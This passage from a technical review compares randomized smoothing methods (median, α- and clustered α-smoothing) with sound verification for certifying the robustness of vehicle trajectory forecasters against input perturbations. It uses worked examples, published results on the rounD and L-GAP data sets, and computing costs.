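| Position, training and testing | 0.300 | 1.171 | 1.724 | 1.174 | 1.185 | 1.206 |
| Control, training and testing | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.685 |

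On L-GAP, they added noise only in testing.

| Noise | Trajectron++: clean | 0.25 m | 1 m | ADAPT: clean | 0.25 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| Position | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 | 1.420 | 1.617 | 2.723 |
| Control | 0.637 | 0.749 | 2.563 | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |

The largest improvement is for Trajectron++ on rounD. Adding control noise in both training and testing reduced its error under the weakest attack by 90%, from 4.989 to 0.487 m. With noise only in testing, the error was 2.822 m, and raising the control noise to 1 m increased it to 10.604 m, about twice the error without smoothing. Schumann and colleagues did not test the noise-trained forecaster without averaging, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from smoothing and how much from training on more varied tracks.

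ADAPT did best when control noise was added only in testing, which halved its error under the strongest attack on L-GAP. Position noise made it worse under every attack on rounD, perhaps because that noise creates large errors in speed. Trajectron++, when trained without noise, did better with position noise than with control noise. This may be because it normally takes velocities as separate inputs, and position noise as Schumann and colleagues define it leaves those unchanged.

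Across all noise settings and displacement limits, smoothing reduced the error in 56 of 108 comparisons. For each forecaster, Schumann and colleagues identify one setting that helped against every attack on both data sets. For Trajectron++, this setting, position noise of 0.25 m, reduced the error on L-GAP by only 1% to 4%, which could be due to chance. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025), which describes a test platform for forecasters, reports that retraining on different parts of the same data changed some forecasters' errors enough to alter their ranking.

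#### A possible artefact on rounD

Trajectron++'s error on rounD rose by almost 5 m under the weakest attack but by only another 1.3 m when the displacement limit quadrupled. *STEP* reports a similar pattern for other forecasters. FJMP's best-of-6 error on rounD rose from 2.0 m to 12.5–12.7 m under every attack, although its code does not support the gradient calculations needed to attack it directly.

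The error depends so little on the attack's target and size that it may come partly from processing the tracks. Converting recorded positions to controls and back could remove fine details that the forecasters rely on. Running the tracks through the motion model without an attack would test this. Such a loss of detail would also help explain why training with control noise succeeds, since those forecasters learn from tracks that have passed through the motion model. On L-GAP, by contrast, Trajectron++'s error rises gradually with the displacement limit, as expected from an attack.

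### The cost in clean accuracy

Schumann and colleagues write in the abstract of their March 2026 paper that smoothing improves robustness "without compromising accuracy in non-adversarial settings". This holds for the best noise setting in three of the four combinations of forecaster and data set. The exception, which they acknowledge in their discussion, is Trajectron++ on rounD, the combination with the largest improvement under attack. Its clean error was 0.116 m without smoothing and at least 0.300 m with it. The smoothed version that best resisted the weakest attack had a clean error of 0.376 m.

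A poor choice of noise can reduce accuracy much more. On rounD, position noise of 1 m in testing raised ADAPT's clean error from 0.537 to 3.541 m. Training with the same noise reduced this to 1.670 m, still about three times the original error. Schumann and colleagues identified the best settings from the test results, so a developer who has to choose a setting in advance may do worse.

Whether smoothing is worth the added error on clean data depends on how common attacks are. For Trajectron++ on rounD, control noise in training and testing adds 0.26 m to the clean error and removes 4.5 m of error under the weakest attack. It therefore lowers the average error only if more than about one vehicle in 18 carries out such an attack. Deliberate attacks are surely much rarer than that, so the reason to use smoothing here is to prevent rare large errors. ADAPT with control noise of 0.25 m in testing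 avoids this trade-off on rounD, because its clean error also fell, from 0.537 to 0.494 m.

Switching forecasters can help as much as smoothing. Under the 1 m attack on rounD, unsmoothed ADAPT had an error of 0.747 m, lower than any smoothed version of Trajectron++.

### Whether the attacks targeted the smoothed forecaster

To attack a smoothed forecaster, an attacker has to calculate how the average of many noisy runs responds to a change in the track. An attack on the base forecaster uses a single run without noise and may fail against the average. Schumann and colleagues do not say which forecaster they attacked, but it was probably the base forecaster, because the group's *STEP* platform alters the data before it runs the forecaster under test.

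Some errors are also lower under attack than on clean tracks. On L-GAP, ADAPT smoothed with position noise of 1 m had an error of 6.576 m on clean tracks and 5.716 m under the strongest attack. An attack aimed at this smoothed forecaster would start from the clean track and try to increase the error, so it should rarely reduce it.

If the attacks did target the base forecasters, the tests show only that smoothing disrupts attacks designed for a different forecaster. Such attacks can be much weaker than ones designed for the forecaster being attacked. *STEP* reports that, on rounD with a 1 m limit, an attack designed for ADAPT raised ADAPT's best-of-6 error by 34%, while attacks designed for two other forecasters raised it by 3% and 5%. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can average the gradient over noisy copies of the track, which takes roughly 20 times the computation for 20 copies.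 The smoothed forecasters' errors under such an attack could therefore be considerably higher than those in the tables.

In a later test with a simulated drone, Figueiredo and colleagues attacked each smoothed controller directly. Attacking smoothed forecasters directly would test them more fairly too.

### Attacks that hide a collision

The March 2026 attacks all try to increase the ADE. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks* also describes an attack in which the vehicle steers into the self-driving car while the forecast stays nearly the same. When applied to the controls on L-GAP, this attack displaced the observed positions by no more than 5 to 7 cm on average, and 72% of the altered future paths led to a collision. The ADE was about the same as without an attack because the program compares the forecast with the original path rather than the altered one.

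Smoothing is unlikely to help here because it makes forecasts more stable, and this attack relies on a stable forecast. A pure robustness certificate would not detect the problem either. Label robustness would not necessarily detect it, since that definition also compares forecasts with the recorded future.

### What a certificate for control noise would cover

When noise is added to the controls, the input in the smoothing theorem is the list of accelerations and curvatures, and the function being smoothed is the motion model followed by the forecaster. A certificate would therefore cover a ball of control changes, each measured relative to its own noise level, rather than a ball of positions.

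Two changes to a track of 10 positions, 0.1 seconds apart on a straight road, show the difference. The table gives their L2 norms.

| Change | Norm in positions | Norm in accelerations |
|---|---|---|
| Random error of 2 cm along the road in each position | 0.06 m | 14 m/s² |
| Extra acceleration of 0.5 m/s² at every step | 0.35 m | 1.5 m/s² |

A position certificate with a radius of 0.1 m covers the typical sensor error but not the extra acceleration. With an acceleration noise of 1.4 m/s², a control certificate can cover the extra acceleration, which is about equal to the noise level. The sensor error is about ten times the noise level, far above the maximum of 3.2 times that TrajRS reaches with 10,000 samples. A control certificate would not cover the sensor error at any radius, because the error also changes the starting position and speed, which receive no noise.

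A control radius also does not correspond to a fixed distance on the road, because the distance depends on speed. At speed $v$, a curvature change of $c$ produces a sideways acceleration of about $v^2c$, so the same change moves a car about four times as far sideways in the same time at 20 m/s as at 10 m/s.

Control noise therefore suits guarantees against a misleading driver, and position noise suits those against sensor errors. But a guarantee against a driver would need a large radius. The 2025 attack can change nine accelerations by up to 2 m/s² each, a change with an L2 norm of up to 6 m/s². That is more than four times the lowest control noise level in the tests and about 1.1 times the highest, before counting any changes in steering.

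## Smoothing that keeps different futures apart

Schumann and colleagues smoothed forecasters by averaging 20 noisy runs. In the L-GAP scenes, an oncoming driver who wants to turn left may turn in front of the self-driving car or wait for it to pass, and averaging can blend these two futures. Suppose 60% of the runs predict that the driver waits, and 40% predict that the car will be 10 m into its turn after two seconds. The average forecast puts the car 4 m into the turn, moving slowly across the self-driving car's lane, which none of the runs predicted and hardly any driver would do.

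Average error does not reveal the problem. If the true probability that the driver waits is 60%, the average path is wrong by 4 m when the driver waits and by 6 m when the driver turns, or 4.8 m on average. A forecast drawn at random from the two futures with the same probabilities is wrong by 10 m in 48% of cases and correct in the rest, which also averages 4.8 m. The median stays out of the gap between the futures, but it predicts waiting and drops the 40% chance of a turn.

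In August 2026, Figueiredo and colleagues proposed clustered α-smoothing, which averages each future separately and keeps its probability. It builds on RS-Reg and α-smoothing, two earlier smoothing methods for networks with numerical outputs.

### RS-Reg and α-smoothing

RS-Reg averages the noisy runs, so, like mean smoothing, it needs outputs with known limits. Otherwise a single outlier could ruin the average. For a finite number of runs, Miri Rekavandi and colleagues also widen the range of outputs that count as valid.

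Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, remove the outliers first. For each output coordinate, their method sorts the $n$ noisy outputs $y_{(1)}\le\dots\le y_{(n)}$, discards a fraction $\alpha$ at each end and averages the rest:

$$g_\alpha(x)=\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k}y_{(i)},\qquad k=\alpha n\ \text{(rounded)}.$$

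Here $\alpha$ is the trimming fraction, not the failure probability it denotes in TrajRS. With $\alpha=0$ the result is the mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches one half the result approaches the median.

The guarantee comes from counting. Fix an interval of acceptable outputs. If at most $k$ of the $n$ outputs lie outside it, trimming removes all of them, and the average of the remaining outputs lies inside. If each run lands inside with probability at least $q$, the smoothed output does so with probability at least

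$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom nj(1-q)^j q^{\,n-j}.$$

For $q=0.9$ and 50 runs, this probability is 99% with $\alpha=0.2$ and 94% with $\alpha=0.15$, but only 0.5% without trimming. The Gaussian shift bound extends the guarantee to perturbed inputs. If 98% of runs land inside the interval at the observed track, at least 90% still do after the track changes by up to $0.77\,\sigma$.

Rekavandi and colleagues tested α-smoothing on a network that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. In one scene, α-smoothing gave almost the same certified errors as RS-Reg, which needed an accepted range three times as wide.

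Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, criticise both methods for centring the accepted range on the base network's output, although the user relies on the smoothed one. They also argue that counting outputs inside a range wastes information. Their own certificate applies to the mean $g$ and uses the variance $C$ of the noisy outputs and the length $G$ of the gradient of $g$. For any input change of length at most $r$, the mean moves by at most

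$$\sqrt{C-\sigma^2G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2}-1-r^2/\sigma^2}\;+\;rG .$$

This removes the need for limits on the output. In the earlier pedestrian example, the third forecast is $4x_0-3x_{-1}$, so $G=5$. With $r=\sigma=0.1$ m, the variance is 0.25 m² and the first term is zero, so the bound is 0.5 m. If we ignore the rare draws in which ReLU changes the forecast, the mean therefore stays between 1.5 and 2.5 m, which is the exact range. The older formula for the mean gave −5.4 to 7.9 m.

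In a test of age estimation from photographs, a version of this certificate that also uses output limits reached an average radius of 2.15, compared with 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing for 59 of 100 images. However, the method estimates $C$ and $G$ from samples with approximate confidence intervals. On rotated digits, attacks broke 2 of 100 certificates, which Zhang and Frank attribute to sampling error.

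None of these certificates solves the problem of the oncoming car. An interval that contains both waiting and turning also contains every position in between, and a tight bound around 4 m would certify a path that nobody drives. Trimming can also produce such paths at random. With 30 runs and $\alpha=0.4$, α-smoothing averages the middle six. In the example, all six predict waiting in 58% of cases and turning in 2%. In the other 40%, some predict waiting and others turning, so their average is a partial turn.

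### Averaging within each future

Clustered α-smoothing groups the noisy forecasts into $M$ clusters, applies α-smoothing within each cluster, and weights each resulting path by its cluster's share of the runs. For example, if 18 of 30 runs predict waiting, 12 predict turning, and $\alpha=0.2$, the method drops three values at each end of the first group and two at each end of the second, then averages the rest. It returns a waiting path with weight 60% and a turning path with weight 40%.

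Formally, the smoothed forecaster draws one of these paths at random according to the weights:

$$g(x)=g_{\alpha,m}(x)\quad\text{with probability}\quad \frac{s_m}{N},$$

where $s_m$ is the number of the $N$ runs in cluster $m$ and $g_{\alpha,m}$ is their trimmed average. A planner could also use all the paths and weights directly.

With only one cluster, the method is the same as α-smoothing. It therefore matches the mean smoothing of Bahari and colleagues at $\alpha=0$ and approaches their median smoothing as $\alpha$ approaches one half.

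To prove a guarantee, the program also draws a box around most of the forecasts in each cluster. Each box $R_m$ sets a lower and an upper limit for every coordinate of the path at every future step. The program then assigns every possible forecast to the nearest box, which divides the output space into cells $V_1,\dots,V_M$. These cells have complicated shapes, but the program never has to construct them because it only needs to measure a forecast's distance from each box.

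### A lower bound on staying in the boxes

The certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed forecast lies in one of the boxes. The bound holds for every input change $\delta$ of L2 length at most $r$:

$$\mathbb P\big(g(x+\delta)\in R_1\cup\dots\cup R_M\big)\ \ge\ \inf_{p_1,\dots,p_M}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\frac sN\;b(s;N,p_m)\;T\!\Big(s,\frac{\underline p_{R_m}}{p_m}\Big).$$

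Here $p_m$ is the probability that one noisy run lands in cell $V_m$, and $b(s;N,p_m)$ is the binomial probability that exactly $s$ of $N$ runs do so. The trimmed average of these $s$ runs lies in the box if at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them fall outside it. $T$ is the probability that this condition holds when each of the $s$ runs lands in the box with probability $\underline p_{R_m}/p_m$. The factor $s/N$ is the probability that the smoothed forecaster draws this mode.

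The Gaussian shift bound limits the unknown probabilities at the perturbed track. It gives the lowest possible probability $\underline p_{R_m}$ for each box and a range for each $p_m$. The infimum is over all cell probabilities that lie in these ranges and add up to 1. With several boxes, it is hard to compute exactly, so Figueiredo and colleagues replace it with a linear program whose answer is slightly lower and therefore still sound.

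The oncoming-car example shows how the bound depends on the radius. Suppose each box contains 85% of the runs in its cell, $\alpha$ is 0.4, all probabilities at the observed track are known, and the program uses very many runs. The formula then gives the following certified probabilities.

| Radius | Two clusters: output in either box | Two clusters: output in the turning box | One cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
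| $0.1\,\sigma$ | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| $0.2\,\sigma$ | 52% | 0% | 100% |
| $0.3\,\sigma$ | 29% | 0% | 100% |
| $0.4\,\sigma$ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With one cluster, the full guarantee holds up to $0.78\,\sigma$, but the single box must cover everything from waiting to turning. Two clusters give informative boxes over a much smaller radius. Less trimming shrinks that radius further, and with $\alpha=0.2$ the two-cluster bound is already zero at $0.1\,\sigma$.

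Pure robustness can hold even if a perturbation removes a forecast that a pedestrian will cross. A bound on the union of boxes has the same gap, since a forecaster that always predicts waiting satisfies it. The column for the turning box addresses this gap, because the theorem also applies to a single box. At $0.1\,\sigma$, it guarantees that the smoothed forecaster still predicts a turn with a probability of at least 36%, so the perturbation cannot remove that forecast.

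Figueiredo and colleagues computed the bound for 20 L-GAP tracks, with boxes around 85% of each cluster and trimming fractions of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The certified probability fell with larger radii and rose with more trimming, as in the calculation above. They add noise to accelerations and curvatures, so these radii are not distances in metres. They acknowledge that the bound is conservative. One reason is that it assumes both the largest increase for a cell and the largest decrease for the box inside it, and no single input change can cause both.

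### Two layers of chance

The certificate involves two probabilities with different meanings. The first is the confidence level, $1-\beta$, that all of the program's limits on the cell and box probabilities are correct, since it estimates those probabilities from samples. Each cluster needs three limits, so the program computes each one with a failure probability of at most $\beta/(3M)$. With enough samples, $\beta$ can be as small as desired.

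The second is the certified probability. Even if every estimate is correct, the smoothed forecast is still random, because it depends on new noise, the forecaster's own random draws and the choice of mode. A certified probability of 90% allows one forecast in ten to fall outside all the boxes. For a car that makes ten forecasts a second, that could mean one such forecast every second. Taking more samples to estimate the probabilities does not remove this allowance.

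#### Fresh samples

The program uses one batch of noisy runs to draw the boxes and a second to measure how often runs land in them. Reusing the first batch would overstate that rate, because the program fitted the boxes to those runs. For example, a box drawn tightly around 100 forecasts contains all 100, but if each forecast had 40 independent coordinates, a new one would fall inside with a probability of only $(99/101)^{40}$, or about 45%. Positions along a path are strongly correlated, so the real overstatement is smaller, but a valid certificate still has to avoid it.

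#### A fixed partition

The shift bound compares how often noisy runs land in the same cell before and after an input change. If the program clustered again at the perturbed track, the cells would move and the bound would no longer apply. The certificate therefore covers a smoothed forecaster that uses the same cells throughout the ball of radius $r$.

A car can meet this condition by clustering once at the observed track and centring the ball there. If the clean track lies within $r$ of it, the certificate also covers the forecast that the same cells would give for the clean track, but not the forecast the car would have made if it had clustered at the clean track. An attacker may therefore be able to influence where the program draws the cells. Figueiredo and colleagues leave input-dependent partitions for future work.

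### Turning or waiting in L-GAP

*Learning Distributions over Trajectories for Human Behavior Prediction* (Mészáros, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) introduced TrajFlow, a forecaster designed to capture the full range of possible paths. A sequence of reversible steps turns Gaussian noise into a summary of a future path, and a recurrent decoder converts the summary into positions.

Figueiredo and colleagues smoothed TrajFlow on L-GAP. The input consists of an acceleration and a curvature for each of the nine steps between ten observed positions, or 18 numbers in total. The output is 40 numbers that give 20 positions over the next two seconds. They compared clustered α-smoothing with both α-smoothing and the plain averaging used in RS-Reg on 200 recorded cases.

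In the first test, a simulated self-driving car goes ahead if the smoothed forecast gives a probability above 95% that the other driver will wait. A decision counts as risky if the car goes and the recorded driver turns. The second test measures the 2-Wasserstein distance between each smoothed forecast and TrajFlow's own forecasts on noisy inputs. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the paths in one distribution must move to match the other.

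| Method | Risky decisions | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 7.5% (15 cases) | 4.70 |
| α-smoothing | 16.5% (33 cases) | 5.18 |
| Clustered α-smoothing | 2.5% (5 cases) | 3.80 |

α-smoothing probably did worst because it discards the minority future. When most noisy runs predict waiting, trimming treats the others as outliers, and the forecast becomes almost certain that the driver will wait. Clustering keeps the chance of a turn, so the car goes less often.

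However, a car can lower its risk rate just by being more cautious, and one that never went would score 0%, so a full comparison also needs the number of safe gaps that each car missed. Some of the caution may come from the noise, since adding noise to the input raised the predicted probability of a turn in one case that Figueiredo and colleagues show. The results cover only smoothed versions of TrajFlow, so they do not show whether smoothing made the decisions safer than the base forecaster's.

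The Wasserstein distance covers all 20 positions at once, so dividing it by $\sqrt{20}$ gives a typical difference per position, which is 0.85 m for clustered α-smoothing and 1.16 m for α-smoothing. Clustered α-smoothing still changes the forecasts because averaging within a cluster removes variation, such as that between fast and slow turns. The 27% improvement is measured against TrajFlow's own noisy forecasts, although the abstract describes it as being closer to the "groundtruth distribution". It therefore shows how well smoothing preserves those forecasts, not how accurate they are. Neither test included an attack, so the certificate is the only evidence that smoothing makes forecasting more robust.

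Figueiredo and colleagues also simulated a quadrotor that could pass obstacles on either side. It crashed on 36 of 100 flights without smoothing, 41 with α-smoothing and 10 with clustered α-smoothing. Clustered α-smoothing therefore had 76% fewer crashes than α-smoothing, while the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 90%.

### Where the method reaches its limits

The boxes must not overlap, and their sides must be parallel to the coordinate axes. Two paths can have separate boxes if they differ clearly in one coordinate at one future step, as a two-second turn and a stationary car do. Separating the boxes is harder on a diagonal road, where cars in two parallel lanes can stay well apart while the boxes around their possible positions overlap, because each box has to cover both faster and slower cars.

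The result also depends on the clustering. For L-GAP, Figueiredo and colleagues wrote a rule specific to this manoeuvre that sorts forecasts by whether the car ends near its starting point or has moved off in the direction of the turn. A car in ordinary traffic would need to find the modes automatically. The quadrotor test did this with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that finds dense groups of points, but DBSCAN's settings need tuning.

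More modes weaken the bound, because each cell has a smaller share of the runs and a shift can change a small share by a larger factor. With the box size and trimming from the table, and equally likely modes, the bound stays at 100% for shifts of up to $0.78\,\sigma$ with one mode, $0.20\,\sigma$ with two and $0.12\,\sigma$ with five. The radius grows in proportion to the noise level, but more noise may blur the forecasts or change the probabilities of the modes.

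As with other smoothing methods, the certificate does not cover the base forecaster. It also needs far more runs than the smoothed output. The quadrotor controller averaged 30 runs to produce its output, but estimating the probabilities for its certificate took another 4,000, not counting those used to draw the boxes.

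## The two guarantees compared on the same terms

The methods differ in the predictor they cover, the norm they use, the property they prove and the information they need.

| Method | Object certified | Norm | Property | Kind of guarantee | True future needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound propagation | Base forecaster | L-infinity or L2 | Limits on each future coordinate | Deterministic | Only for label robustness | No sampling, but hard to predict |
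| TrajPAC | Base forecaster | L-infinity | Label or pure robustness | PAC | Only for label robustness | 7,000–42,000 samples per case |
| Median smoothing | Smoothed forecaster | L2 | A box around each future position | Probabilistic, if corrected for sampling error | No | 100 runs per forecast as published, more for valid bounds |
| TrajRS | Majority vote of noisy runs | L2 | Most noisy runs stay within an error limit | Probabilistic | Yes | 200,000 to 1 million forecasts per case |
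| Clustered α-smoothing | Smoothed forecaster with fixed cells | L2 | Minimum probability that the forecast lies in given boxes | Probabilistic | No | In the drone test, 30 runs per output and 4,000 more to certify it |

A search of papers since June 2025 found no test that applied both sound verification and smoothing to the same forecaster. Recent papers on forecasters, such as those by Schumann et al. and Figueiredo et al., test only smoothing. Calculations on small examples can still show how the two guarantees relate.

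### Both methods on one forecaster

In the three-step example from the earlier sections, a pedestrian moves from 0 to 0.5 m and the forecaster repeats the last forward movement. As long as the pedestrian moves forward, the forecast for step $k$ is $(k+1)x_0-k\,x_{-1}$. If each input can change by up to $r$, linear bound propagation finds the exact range, which extends $r(2k+1)$ on either side of the forecast. If the L2 norm of the input change is at most $R$, median smoothing gives a range that extends $R\sqrt{(k+1)^2+k^2}$ on either side, whatever the noise level.

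| Step | Forecast (m) | Exact range, L-infinity radius 0.1 m | Median smoothing, L2 radius 0.1 m | Median smoothing, L2 radius 0.141 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | ±0.30 | ±0.22 | ±0.32 |
| 2 | 1.5 | ±0.50 | ±0.36 | ±0.51 |
| 3 | 2.0 | ±0.70 | ±0.50 | ±0.71 |

At a radius of 0.1 m, smoothing appears to give tighter bounds, but it covers fewer inputs. The L-infinity set is a square with sides of 0.2 m, and the L2 set, which smoothing covers, is the circle that just fits inside it. For that circle, linear bound propagation gives the same bounds as smoothing: ±0.22, ±0.36 and ±0.50 m. To cover the whole square, smoothing needs a circle through its corners, with a radius of $0.1\sqrt2\approx0.141$ m, which makes its bounds slightly wider than the exact ranges.

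The two methods agree so closely because the forecaster is linear near the observed track, which makes its median output over noisy inputs equal to its ordinary output. The smoothing bounds here are also the theoretical ones, and a program that estimates them from samples has to widen them.

### Converting between the norms

For an input with $n$ coordinates, an L2 ball of radius $R$ contains a box that allows each coordinate to change by up to $R/\sqrt n$. Covering a box with half-width $r$ requires an L2 radius of $r\sqrt n$. The pedestrian tracks of Bahari and colleagues have 18 coordinates, so an L2 radius of 0.1 m covers changes of up to 0.024 m in every coordinate. This is close to the 0.03 m in the TrajPAC tests, although the published radii differ by a factor of more than three. Covering TrajPAC's box for a pedestrian and ten neighbours, with eight positions each, would take an L2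 radius of 0.40 m.

Conversion can also loosen the bounds. For a linear forecast with weights $w$, the exact maximum change over a box is $r\lVert w\rVert_1$, while smoothing over the enclosing ball gives $r\sqrt n\,\lVert w\rVert_2$. The two are equal if all weights have the same magnitude, but if only one weight is nonzero, the smoothing bound is $\sqrt n$ times the exact maximum.

Suppose the pedestrian forecaster received all 18 coordinates but still used only two. The exact limit for the third step would remain 0.7 m above the forecast, while smoothing over the enclosing ball would give a limit 2.1 m above it. Smoothing does not use the network's weights, so its bound must allow for changes in all 18 coordinates. Real forecasters probably fall between these extremes, because in the TrajPAC tests recent positions tended to matter more than older ones.

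The inscribed box understates how much random noise an L2 ball covers. If each of the 18 coordinates has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, about 88% of noisy tracks lie within an L2 radius of 0.1 m. Only 8% lie inside TrajPAC's 3 cm box, and fewer than 1% lie inside the inscribed 2.4 cm box. A box would need a half-width of 5.4 cm to contain 88% of the tracks, because one of the 18 coordinates is often off by much more than the standard deviation, even though the overall size of the error varies little from track to track. An L2 radius is therefore better suited to independent sensor noise, and a box to errors with a known limit on each coordinate.

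Until recently, some of these comparisons were hard to express in VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification problems. Version 1.0 did not allow linear constraints that combine several variables, or the sum of squares in an L2 ball. It also did not allow properties that apply one network twice, which pure robustness requires. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, allows nonlinear operations and multiple networks. Developers can now write both problems in VNN-LIB, although each tool still has to support the operations involved.

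### Where the guarantees disagree

The guarantees can differ completely for a nonlinear forecaster. Suppose a forecaster with one input outputs 5 m for inputs between 0.05 and 0.06 m, and 0 m for all other inputs. The observed input is 0 m and the perturbation radius is 0.1 m.

A sound verifier must report an upper bound of at least 5 m, because an input of 0.055 m is within the radius and produces an output of 5 m. If the safety limit is 1 m, the forecaster fails verification.

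Median smoothing with $\sigma=0.1$ m gives a different answer. At the observed input, the noisy input falls inside the spike with probability

$$\Phi(0.6)-\Phi(0.5)\approx0.034 .$$

For $R=\sigma$, the upper bound on the median is the 0.841 quantile of the outputs. Since 96.6% of the outputs are 0, this quantile is also 0, and so is the lower bound. The theorem therefore certifies that the smoothed forecaster outputs 0 m for every input within the radius. The certificate is correct, because even for an input centered on the spike, only 4% of noisy inputs would fall inside it.

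Both answers are right, but they describe different predictors. If a car runs the base forecaster, an input error of 5.5 cm moves the forecast by 5 m, and the smoothing certificate does not apply. The spike does no harm if the car runs the smoothed forecaster instead. Whether removing the spike is desirable depends on why it exists. It may be an accident of training or a learned response to a rare signal.

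If the noise level $\sigma$ is below about 7 mm and the true input is at the centre of the spike, more than half of the noisy inputs fall inside the spike, so the smoothed forecaster also outputs 5 m.

Neither guarantee implies the other, because the disagreement can also go the other way. One forecaster, for example, outputs 0 m for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 m, and 5 m outside that range. A verifier can prove that the output is 0 m everywhere within the radius. With $\sigma=0.1$ m, the smoothed forecaster also depends on inputs beyond the radius. At an input of 0.1 m, 52% of the noisy copies fall outside the range, so the median output is 5 m and smoothing has made the forecaster less robust.

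TrajPAC examines the base forecaster, as a verifier does, but only at sampled inputs. The spike takes up 5% of the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 m, so thousands of uniform samples are almost certain to include a point in it. If the spike were only 0.01 mm wide, 12,000 samples would miss it about 55% of the time, and TrajPAC would then report that the forecaster is robust. A sound verifier would still have to report at least 5 m, however narrow the spike.

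#### Verifying the smoothed forecaster directly

A developer could draw the noise once and reuse it for every forecast. The smoothed forecaster would then be an ordinary network made of many copies of the base forecaster, and a verifier could check it without any sampling error. But the verifier gets a loose bound if it bounds each copy separately. In the spike example, roughly 64% of the copies can each be moved into the spike by an input change of up to 0.1 m, but the change needed differs from copy to copy. Combining their separate worst cases therefore gives a worst-case median of 5 m.

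In reality, one input change moves all the copies together, and only about 4% of them can be in the spike at the same time. A verifier would have to track this shared change through every copy of the network. The smoothing theorem accounts for it automatically, but the resulting guarantee is probabilistic.

### Computing costs

Sampling time is easy to predict because it is the number of noisy or perturbed tracks multiplied by the time the forecaster takes for each. The table uses the speeds from the TrajPAC tests, about 52 tracks per second for Trajectron++ and 0.135 for the diffusion model MID.

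| Task for one case | Tracks | Trajectron++ | MID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing, as published | 100 | 2 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Simple PAC test that counts violations | 459 | 9 seconds | 57 minutes |
| Median smoothing with a larger sample | 1,000 | 19 seconds | 2 hours |
| TrajRS for the best of 20 forecasts | 10,000 | 3 minutes | 21 hours |
| TrajPAC | 42,000 (MID: 7,000) | 13 minutes | 14 hours |

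Faster hardware would shorten all of these times, but the ratios between sample counts would stay the same. Median smoothing needs the least computation only because its published version does not correct for sampling error.

No comparable measurements exist for sound verification of a forecaster, but its arithmetic is easy to estimate for a plain recurrent network with $d$ hidden units. One step of a forecast takes about $d^2$ multiplications. Back-substitution carries a row of coefficients for each of the $d$ pre-activations, so each of its steps takes about $d^3$. A forecaster with 20 steps needs 210 of these steps for the upper bounds and another 210 for the lower ones. Compared with one forecast, the cost is

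$$\frac{2\times210\times d^3}{20\times d^2}=21\,d .$$

With 128 hidden units, this is as much arithmetic as computing about 2,700 forecasts. An LSTM has four sets of pre-activations, which raises the figure to about 10,800, not counting the work of finding planes for the gate products. One pass of linear bound propagation therefore takes about as much arithmetic as the sampling methods.

Verification takes more computation when the bounds are too loose and the verifier has to split the problem. Lin and Hong allow up to 31 splits, which can require 62 more passes over part of the network, and the answer may still be "unknown". Smoothing may also fail to certify a forecast, but the number of runs it needs is known in advance.

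Verification times are hard to predict, as tests on image classifiers show. For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 problems reached the limit without an answer. These alone used about 35 days of computing time, even though the networks had been trained with methods meant to make certification easier. For one pair of networks, widening the layers raised the share of unsolved problems from 6.6% to 14.3%.

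#### Costs on the road

Smoothing, unlike verification on recorded cases, requires extra runs of the network for every forecast on the road. If a car forecasts the movements of 20 road users ten times a second, it needs 200 runs per second without smoothing and 20,000 with 100 noisy copies of each input. A graphics card can process these copies in parallel, but the extra work still leaves less computing capacity for the car's other software.

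Median smoothing is more practical if the car needs a certificate for the track it is currently observing, because it can compute one from the same noisy runs as the forecast, as long as it uses enough of them. A verifier would have to finish a full analysis within a fraction of a second. Interval arithmetic is fast enough because it takes little more computation than two forecasts, but its bounds quickly become too wide to be useful.

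### False proofs from verifiers

Zhou and colleagues exposed software errors in verifiers by using problems with 206 hidden counterexamples. Any proof a verifier reported for these problems had to be false. α,β-CROWN reported 10 false proofs when it split activations and 7 when it split the input region. A 2023 version of the verifier Marabou reported 29.

The α,β-CROWN errors came from average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with its mean. A shared library computed bounds as if the distance between neighbouring windows always equalled their width, so the bounds were wrong for networks where the two differ. The cause of the Marabou errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

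No verifier gave a false proof for the networks with only convolutional or fully connected layers and ReLU. This is reassuring for simple networks but less so for forecasters, where verifiers must also bound gates, attention and other operations that developers have tested less thoroughly. The benchmark contains no recurrent networks.

The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this kind, some with hidden counterexamples. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report.

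| Tool | Accepted proofs | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |

A wrong answer can be either a false proof or an invalid counterexample, and only a false proof makes a network look safer than it is. α,β-CROWN found far more hidden counterexamples than most other tools, but its own team proposed the benchmark. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. It gave no wrong answers in the regular part of the competition and came second overall.

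Across the regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN gave 3,164 correct answers and one wrong one. NeuralSAT gave 2,637 correct answers and 94 wrong ones, and five of the 13 tools gave no wrong answers. These counts may miss some false proofs, because when tools disagree, a proof counts as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

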